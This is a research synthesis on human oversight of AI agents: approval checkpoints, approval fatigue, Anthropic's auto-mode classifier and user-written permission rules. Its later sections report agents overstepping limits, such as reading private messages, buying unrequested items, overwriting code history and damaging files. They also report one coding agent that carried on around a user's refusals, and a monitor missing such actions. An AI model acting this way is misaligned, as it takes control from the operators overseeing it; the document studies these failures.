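| Form | What the operator can change | Evidence on use | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an input | How the system weighs one factor, set once in advance | 58% chose the system, compared with 44% who had no say; could be chance | Accuracy of the forecasts hardly changed |
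| Editing the output | Each result, usually within a limit | 68–76% chose the system, compared with 32–47% who couldn't edit | Better overall, because more people used the system; unlimited edits made its forecasts worse |
| Editing the plan | The steps, before the agent starts | Not measured | Helped with one flawed plan and harmed a good one |
| Approving each action | Any action the agent proposes, but not one it leaves out | Not measured | Significantly more correct results on one task in six |
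| Veto | Any action she stops in time | Not measured for agents | Not measured for agents |
| Preview with a pause | Whether an action goes ahead, and in what form | Not measured; 15 of 20 students asked for better previews | Not measured |
| Activity log | Nothing directly | Not measured | Not measured |
| Undo | A finished action, if it is reversible and she notices it | Not measured; trust fell in one study although the user could delete the entries | Not measured |

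## What asking a person costs in time

Suppose the manager's agent finishes drafting an email to the supplier at 10:00 and waits for her approval. She is writing a report with her notifications off, so she doesn't see the request until 10:40. She reads the draft in two minutes, spends another minute deciding whether it is too blunt, and approves it. The agent sends the email at once, but she needs three more minutes to find her place in the report.

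| Part of the delay | Added to the task | Taken from her own work |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | 40 minutes | None |
| Reading the draft | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Deciding | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Resuming | A moment, for the agent to send the email | 3 minutes, for her to find her place |
| Total | 43 minutes | 6 minutes |

The middle column is the latency, and the right-hand column is the operator's working time. Reducing one can increase the other. If the agent's request made her phone ring, the email might go out by 10:04, but the call would interrupt her mid-sentence. If the agent showed her all the day's drafts at four o'clock, she would lose her place only once, but the email would be six hours late.

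A six-hour delay doesn't matter if the supplier's office is closed until the next morning, but even the 43 minutes are too long if the supplier stops taking orders at 10:30. The agent may also have other work to do while it waits.

### Measuring the wait

Researchers have only begun to measure how long AI agents wait for people. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long approvals take. For cases where a person has to take over from an agent, the paper separates the time she takes to acknowledge the request from the time she takes to gain competent control. Someone can click "I'm on it" within seconds and still need ten minutes to understand the problem.

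Existing records can overstate the wait. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where AI agents write code and engineers approve it. It measures the time from when a request is opened to when someone other than its author first approves it. But an agent can open a request before it has finished the code, so this time can include some of the agent's own work. To measure only the wait, a company would have to record when the agent stopped working.

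The average can also mislead, because most cases may not wait at all. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) sets out a simple model of this for financial systems, without measuring it. If the agent takes time *L* over every case, and a share *h* of the cases also wait a time *W* for a person, the average time is

*L* + *h* × *W*

Suppose the agent takes one minute per case and sends one case in ten to a person, who takes four hours to answer. The average is then 25 minutes, but nine cases in ten take one minute and the tenth takes just over four hours. Doubling the agent's speed would cut the average by half a minute, while sending half as many cases to a person would cut it by 12 minutes.

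Some coding agents already limit the number of waits this way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that act freely inside a sandbox, an area isolated from everything outside it, and stop for approval only when an action would cross its boundary. The manager's agent could similarly write and rewrite drafts without asking, because only sending one affects anybody else.

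Many tasks can also tolerate some delay. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66 percent of deployed agents were allowed minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 projects the researchers studied through interviews needed real-time answers, including voice agents. Most of the others did background work that would have taken a person far longer. However, the survey asked how long people would wait for an agent, and an agent may wait much longer for a person. It also covered agents that companies had chosen to deploy, and those companies may have avoided using agents where minutes matter.

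### When a check saves time

Asking a person takes time, but it can also save time by catching a mistake before the agent builds on it. If an agent puts the wrong item in a spreadsheet at step 2 and the operator finds out at step 12, the agent may have to redo eleven steps.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people use three commercial or publicly available agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most agents let people check only the finished result, which dissatisfied seven of the eight. But checking every step was unattractive too, and one participant said they would rather do the job alone.

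People dealt with the agents' mistakes in a similar way each time. They looked at the result (*confirm*). If it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error (*diagnose*), told the agent how to fix it (*correct*), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (*redo*). Zhou and colleagues call this the CDCR pattern. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

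The model uses this pattern to choose checkpoints, the steps at which the agent stops for the user to check its work. Each step *m* has a probability *p*(*m*) of being correct if all earlier steps were correct. After an error, the model counts every later step as wrong. The agent gets no feedback on whether its work is correct until the user checks it.

Suppose the user has just verified step *i* of a task with *N* steps, and the next checkpoint is at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

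*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*(*j*) + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D* + *f*(*m*) + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and:

- *c*(*j*) is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step *j*.
- *P* is the probability that all the steps since *i* are right, which is *p*(*i* + 1) × … × *p*(*j*).
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time to finish from step *j*, using the best checkpoints from there on. At the end of the task it is zero.
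- *F*(*m*) is the probability that the first error is at step *m*. It equals the probability that all the steps between *i* and *m* went right, multiplied by 1 − *p*(*m*).
- *D* is the time to diagnose the error by inspecting each step from *i* + 1 to *m*.
- *f*(*m*) is the time to tell the agent how to correct it.
- *R* is the time the agent takes to redo the steps from *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time to finish from the last step that was right.

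The formula is recursive because the time from one step depends on the best possible times from other steps. Zhou and colleagues solve it by dynamic programming, a method that solves the smallest version of a problem first and reuses the answer in larger ones. With one step left, the only option is to check at the end, so the program calculates the expected time for that. With two steps left, it uses that time to compare stopping after the next step with going straight to the end. It works back to the start, storing the best next checkpoint for each step. If the user finds an error and returns to step 4, the program looks up the checkpoint stored for step 4. It needs to recalculate only if the agent changes its plan.

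The formula leaves out correction time, *f*(*m*), because the user has to correct each error no matter when she finds it, so including that time wouldn't change where the checkpoints go. It also leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

### A task with two steps

In a hypothetical two-step task, each step has a 90 percent chance of success. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

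With only the second step left, the user spends one unit confirming it. One time in ten it is wrong, and she spends a unit on diagnosis, waits a unit for the agent to redo it, and is back where she started. If *x* is the expected time,

*x* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* ≈ 1.33

Checking after each step means going through this twice, which takes about 2.67 units.

If she checks only at the end, there are two ways to fail. The first error is at step 1 with probability 0.1. She then diagnoses one step, the agent redoes both, and the whole task is again unverified. The first error is at step 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In that case she inspects both steps, the agent redoes one, and she has only the second step left to verify, which takes 1.33 units. If *y* is the expected time,

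*y* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33), so *y* ≈ 1.88

Checking at the end is faster here, but the order reverses if the agent is unreliable enough.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Check only at the end | Check each step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The threshold also depends on the other times, so it can be higher than three successes in five steps. If the agent needs ten units of time to redo a step and succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking each step takes about 4.7 units, while checking only at the end takes about 4.9. Steps that are slow to redo therefore justify checks even when the agent is fairly reliable. Longer tasks do too, because an early error spoils more work.

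Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated checkpoints for a 16-step image-editing task. At 70 percent success per step or less, the model put a checkpoint after nearly every step. The number of checkpoints fell quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent only the final check remained. When they made four middle steps less reliable, checkpoints clustered around those four.

### Testing the checkpoints

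Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, from a university community, supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted errors copied from real agents. In shopping, for example, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item.

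| Domain | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time with one check at the end | Time with checkpoints | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7.46% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 15.64% |
| All three | 8–16 | – | 265 seconds | 229 seconds | 13.54% |

Asking more often therefore made the tasks faster. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) also preferred the checkpoints, and seven preferred to check at the end. Most disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted their work.

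The time saved depended on when the agent made its error. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early, but by only 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5 percent slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing and a late error left little work to redo.

Most of the saving was in elapsed time. Participants spent 17 percent less time on diagnosis, but this saved them only about four seconds per task because diagnosis averaged 22 seconds. Nearly all of the rest of the saving came from the agent redoing less work. Participants also spent longer on confirmations in total, though each one was quicker, so their own work may have taken at least as long with checkpoints as without them.

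The distinction hardly mattered to participants who had to sit and watch a screen that said "Agent is working", but it would matter to a manager who answers other messages while the agent works. She may care very little about thirty-six seconds of the agent's time and more about an extra interruption.

### What the saving depends on

The model doesn't include the time an operator takes to notice a request or to get back to other work. Participants in the experiment were already looking at the screen, so both took almost no time. In the two-step example at 50 percent success, adding half a unit of noticing time to each check raises both totals to 10 units, so checking each step no longer saves time. The experiment's average saving was 36 seconds, all of which would be lost if an operator took a minute to notice one extra checkpoint. These checkpoints suit someone already watching the agent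 much better than someone who has left it to run.

Every trial in the comparison also contained exactly one error. By the researchers' estimates of the agent's accuracy, about a third of real runs would contain none. For instance, the chance that all eight shopping steps succeed is 0.875 to the eighth power, or 34 percent. In runs without errors, checkpoints could only add time. Other runs would contain several errors, and checkpoints would probably save more time in those than they did in the experiment. The 13.54 percent therefore isn't an estimate of what users would save on average.

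In the model, a user who checks a step always recognises whether it is right. Most people who reviewed plans in He and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell a flawed plan from a sound one, and even in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A missed error is worse than the model predicts, because the model treats everything before a verified step as correct and the user won't look there again.

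Errors also don't always affect later steps. If an agent copies twelve invoices into a spreadsheet and gets the third one wrong, the nine after it may be fine. The user can fix one line at the end, and an early check would have saved no time. In two trials of the first study, participants corrected a spreadsheet themselves at the end and never asked the agent to redo anything.

Agents have also become much more capable since the research behind the model's numbers. To show that agents need supervision, Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of about 30 percent on tasks with many steps, from tests of AI models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. They justify their experiment's accuracy of 90 percent per step by noting that it gives a similar success rate, about 35 percent, over ten steps. An agent that completes 85 percent of 16-step tasks without help gets about 99 percent of its steps right, and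 at that accuracy the model's recommended schedule is a single check at the end.

Better agents may also take on longer tasks with steps that take hours, which would push the calculation the other way. The formula still applies, but each operator needs figures for her own agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate of the agent's success rate and updating it as the agent works. For example, the estimate could start as if the agent had got 9 out of 10 steps right. If the agent then gets 90 steps right in a row, the estimate rises to 99 out of 100. Checks become rarer as the agent's record improves, which one participant compared to the way people treat a new employee. The experiment used fixed schedules and did not test this.

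The study also didn't test whether the model's checkpoints are better placed than, say, one halfway through the task, because participants compared them only with a check at the end. The model accounts only for time. An agent that is 99 percent reliable might need no intermediate checks by this calculation, but it still shouldn't delete a folder without asking. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for such actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

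### Whether delay itself lowers trust

An operator might also think less of an agent because it is slow. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) tested this for forecasts in seven studies with 1,928 participants, reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*.

In one of the studies, participants imagined they were sales officers and read predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. They were told that some predictions had arrived immediately and others after a long pause. Participants rated the predictions' accuracy from 1 to 7.

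| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness made the colleague look much better and the algorithm slightly worse. Participants thought that both had put in more effort when they were slow. Extra effort makes a good impression when a task is hard, because it suggests care, but not when the task is easy. Forecasting was considered difficult for a person by 81 percent of participants, and easy for an algorithm by 79 percent.

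Efendić and colleagues described some predictions to participants as difficult because little information was available. Participants rated these predictions as more accurate when they were made slowly, whether by a person or an algorithm. People seem to compare the time a task took with the time they think it should take, rather than simply disliking slow machines.

In another study, the effect grew with experience. Participants saw 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was either always fast or always slow. The slow algorithm's ratings were 0.44 points lower than the fast one's on the first prediction and 0.78 points lower on the last. An operator who uses an agent every day might become even more sensitive to delay, but the study covered only one sitting, not months of use.

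Slowness also affected people's choices when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 participants saw response times in seconds, roughly 1 to 3 for fast predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They chose three football predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5 percent of their choices, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if speed made no difference. Speed was assigned at random, so it was no guide to accuracy.

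These results apply only loosely to an agent that waits for approval. The algorithms were themselves slow, whereas the manager knows that her agent took 43 minutes because she didn't answer, so she has no reason to conclude that the email was difficult for it. She may still be annoyed if she comes back from lunch expecting a finished job and finds that the agent stopped after two minutes to ask a question. Her supplier, who sees only a late reply, might draw the wrong conclusion about the agent or about her.

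*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) found that people could prefer a website that made them wait over one that gave identical results instantly, if the slower site showed the work it was doing. An agent could use this by telling the operator what it has finished and what it is waiting for. But the finding is about customers who watched a search, and a progress display might not make the wait easier for someone who has to supply the missing answer herself.

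Newer research suggests that people may now think better of AI models that take longer to respond. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports a study on response times and warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust a slow system too much. This needn't contradict the forecasting studies, in which algorithms also looked better when they worked slowly on a hard task. People may think writing a good answer is harder for a machine than calculating a sales figure. A pause affects how good the output seems, but it improves the output only if someone uses the time to check it.

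### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions can't wait for a person's approval. A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a steep turn may have seconds before the aircraft hits the ground, and asking would be useless. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control without asking the pilot.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. In *Auto GCAS*, an undated page, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

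Earlier systems only warned pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give three reasons why warnings weren't enough. The systems gave false alarms, which reduce trust. An unconscious or disoriented pilot couldn't respond to a warning. And a pilot who did respond might misread the warning or make the wrong manoeuvre.

Auto-GCAS leaves the pilot some control. Two arrowheads on his display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system takes over, so a conscious pilot can pull up first. According to a news report from Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, pilots check before takeoff that it is on. They can also switch it off during operations, so leaving it on amounts to consent in advance.

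The sources are less clear about what a pilot can do once the recovery has begun. Lockheed Martin mentions an override function, while Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* states that the system locks the pilot's controls. An override would let a pilot veto the recovery, but an unconscious pilot can't use it.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on aviation safety, describes pilots' "fierce resistance" to the idea during its development, which began by 1983. It attributes their later trust partly to repeated redesign and to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots.

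The developers also let pilots decide how late the system should act. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. Based on these flights, the developers set the system to take over when only 1.5 seconds remain to pull up and avoid the ground. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014), pilots said that the system never acts sooner than they would. An earlier automatic recovery might interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose, and the developers ranked not interfering with the pilot above avoiding a collision.

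The same approach could work for an agent that has seconds to block a suspicious payment. It can't ask the accountant about each one, but its designers can show her past payments beforehand and ask which she would have wanted it to stop. She would then have a say in the rule, though not in each decision. Giving people a similar say did not clearly increase use in the share-price experiment, but the students there, unlike the accountant, would have had time to correct each forecast.

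Both studies of the pilots' trust drew on interviews and surveys of 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. Lyons and colleagues found that its success in avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust. Its reliability, the arrowheads and a recovery manoeuvre that matched the pilots' training also helped. Most of the pilots said they would be comfortable with a system at level 7, which acts and then informs them. Operators can evidently still trust a system that leaves them out of a decision, at least when they have helped to set its limits and it acts only when they can't.

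Eleven of the pilots also drew how their trust had changed as they gained experience. At first they trusted the system less than its capability warranted, but they ended only slightly below the right level. Several pilots still showed signs of future disuse, as they thought Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. There were also signs of misuse, as three of the 15 said that having it would change how they flew, and one had felt comfortable flying lower. Pilots disagreed about the arrowheads because a display that shows how close a crash is can also help someone fly closer to the ground.

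These pilots had helped develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more favourable to it. They also gave their opinions before the system entered regular service. Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed operational F-16 pilots during its first years in use for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Interviews alone can't show how often those pilots switched it off.

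## When approval becomes a reflex

Suppose the manager lets her agent send email again, as long as she approves each message. In the first week she reads every draft and corrects several. By the third week she has approved two hundred, nearly all of them fine, and she taps "approve" on her phone without opening new drafts. The agent still waits for her, so her suppliers still get late replies, but nobody checks what the emails say.

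Researchers call this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard it as a core vulnerability. It resembles nurses ignoring hospital alarms, but it is harder to spot because the requests still get answered. An operator who stops reading them usually approves them, since refusing would hold up the work.

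### What users of Claude Code approve

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, it originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

A careful reviewer could also approve 97 percent of requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests probably concerned safe, routine commands. The difference between the 3 and 39 percent rejection rates does show that users don't approve whatever appears on the screen. But it doesn't measure attention, since a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want to change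 a step.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Unlike the manager in the first example, who disabled her agent because it didn't ask, these users kept their agent and turned off its requests for approval. Being left out of routine decisions evidently didn't drive them away, and many of them chose it. They had less at stake than she did in most of those decisions, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse changes to their own files, while a sent email can't be recalled.

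*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any code. People don't file reports about sessions that went well, so these counts can't show how risky it is to switch the requests off.

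### Planted dangerous commands

To find out whether people read approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

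The published counts allow a fuller comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Running the check and also asking these testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands the check missed.

The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who answered fastest.

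But fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because even early on, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. If everyone had done as well as the early group, testers would have rejected 17 percent of these commands overall instead of 13.6 percent. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, and others may not have recognised the danger.

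Anthropic published these results to justify a new default, in which the automated check replaces most requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer guarding her company's database. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands people miss at work. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

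### Letting a model approve instead

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, explains how the check works. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead the model to approve something it shouldn't.

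The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders with more reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the two stages together. But the second stage also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could be between about 9 and 30 percent.

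In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes.

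When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. So the user still has a say, but mostly in cases the model has already marked as doubtful.

Anthropic adds two comparisons from real use. Business customers who adopted the mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for merging. But these customers chose the mode themselves, and teams that already produced a lot of code may have been the most eager to adopt it. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Here too users chose their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model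 graded the harm.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let people decide beforehand what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading their private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

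One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided on only ten actions, which included all the overreach, because an AI model had cleared eight harmless ones in advance. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions of any other kind ran automatically.

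| | Approve every action | Model clears some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 participants from the original, randomised recruitment.

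The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. They chose "ask" even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, though they couldn't have known that. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

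It is less clear why they approved so many. People who felt strongly about some kind of action had already ruled it out, so the remaining requests may have been the ones they minded least. But that can't explain the whole gap. Even if they would have refused all 46 overreaching actions that their "allow" and "never" rules decided, they would still have approved 133 out of 245, or 54 percent, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, and they assumed that whatever reached them was acceptable, though Yan's experiment can't confirm this.

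They don't seem to have clicked faster, since they took about nine seconds over each request, compared with about eight in the group that saw every action. However, that group's requests included trivial ones, such as adding a trip to the calendar. A session of 18 actions is also too short to tire many people, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which the tasks didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Approvals that contradict people's own earlier answers are a better sign of trouble. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. When such actions later came up for approval in the rule-writing group, participants approved 24 of 56. They may have reconsidered once they saw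 the details, or just gone along with the request.

Participants in all three groups felt a high sense of control. Neither that feeling nor their willingness to use such an assistant differed reliably between those with their own rules and the others. Being asked about seven fewer actions did not noticeably put people off, at least when they had set the rules themselves. But a company that judged its approval system by how much control people felt would have missed that 60 percent of the overreach was going through.

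### How attention changes with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Blockchain News's report on the paper says new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. If a turn is the work the agent does after one message, interruptions rose from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

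*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. In Billings's terms for pilots, these users have moved from management by consent to management by exception. But users who interrupt more aren't necessarily paying more attention. They have to interrupt to stop an agent they've let run, whereas someone who approves each action can simply refuse. The agent may also do more in each turn when it doesn't have to wait for approval, which leaves more to interrupt.

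The experienced users aren't typical operators. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent would have left long before reaching that number. Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted fewer requests from the start and only changed the setting later.

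In a smaller study, participants' attention faded within a single visit. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 people at an American research laboratory corrected plans for a team of AI agents. Each person worked on eight questions in a visit lasting 70 to 171 minutes. Early on, they often checked intermediate results or redid calculations by hand, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. Meanwhile, their average trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, a pattern the researchers call a "trust-fatigue paradox".

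The two trust scores measure different things, though. The first is about whether information from language models is accurate, and the second is about whether two editing features in the study's software made appropriate changes. A person could give different scores on the two without having changed her mind. The researchers also observed the decline in checking without counting the checks, and they attribute it to tiredness and hurry. The study still gives a reason not to use trust as the only measure of success, because an operator can report high trust in an agent whose work she no longer checks.

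Programmers describe the same decline in their own work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
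| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. In response to another question, 70.1 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. The respondents came from professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented.

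Interviewees gave reasons other than boredom. One programmer with three hours to finish a job said he would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines, so designers shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. An agent might therefore be wrong to infer from the manager's two hundred taps that she no longer wanted to see her emails.

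Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He felt that it had worked around his refusals, and couldn't tell whether its new approach respected them. Agents often try another route when someone blocks the first, which is useful if the person objected only to one command but infuriating if they objected to the whole idea.

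### Asking less often, or asking about larger choices

One response is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for a coding agent. Under the first, the reviewer gets five requests and reads each one. Under the second, she gets three hundred and approves a malicious action near the end without noticing, so the outcome is worse despite the additional oversight. The paper's results come from a model of how reviewers tire, not from observations of real reviewers.

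The figures from Anthropic's testers give a rough idea of when asking less would help. Suppose a person stops 17 percent of dangerous actions when she gets few requests and 5 percent when she gets many. A filter that lets most actions run unasked will then protect her better than asking about everything, as long as it passes on a share *s* of the dangerous ones such that

*s* × 0.17 > 0.05, so *s* > 0.29

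A filter that misses two-thirds of the dangerous actions would still be good enough, but even a perfect filter would only bring her to 17 percent. Asking her less often helps little unless she reads the rare requests much more carefully than the testers read their early ones, or the filter also blocks actions without her.

The other response is to change what people are asked about. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that an approval request gives only the appearance of supervision unless the user knows what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can change its course. They want designers to keep some interruptions, choosing the points where it is worth stopping to inspect the work. Some products already ask for more than a yes or no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for instance, can return a proposed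 action to the operator, who can change its details before it runs.

Users' readiness to reject plans and the extra care programmers say they take over deletions support this view. But most people in the plan approval experiments couldn't tell a flawed plan from a sound one, and Yan's participants approved much of the overreach even though they had a plain description of every action, including the price or the recipient. Clear information makes a good decision possible, but people may still approve actions they should reject.

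A third group of proposals would keep the requests and help reviewers stay attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks before they tire, having them regularly do the work without AI, and giving reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. These are plausible remedies for inattention, though rotation isn't possible when a manager is the only person who can approve her own email.

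A company could combine the first two approaches by checking individual commands automatically and asking people about plans and irreversible actions. The choice between them matters most when an action is safe but the operator still wants a say. The manager's original email was polite and accurate. An automated check for dangerous actions would probably have let it through, and she would have been just as annoyed, because such a check can catch mistakes in her place but doesn't give her the say she wanted.

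### Finding out whether anyone still reads

An employer can test its own approvals with a version of Anthropic's method. The agent's software would occasionally show the manager a draft with a planted mistake, such as a wrong order number, and send the correct version if she approved it. The share of mistakes she caught would indicate how reliable her approvals were, which her approval rate and stated trust cannot. Repeating the test would show whether she was catching fewer mistakes over time. Ray and colleagues propose this kind of decline from a baseline as a measure of alert fatigue.

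Testing her on ten planted mistakes takes about two and a half working weeks if she reviews forty drafts a day and one in every fifty contains a mistake. If she misses all ten, her true catch rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Telling her about the test beforehand would probably make her more careful for a while, but if she wasn't told and found out later, she might trust her employer less.

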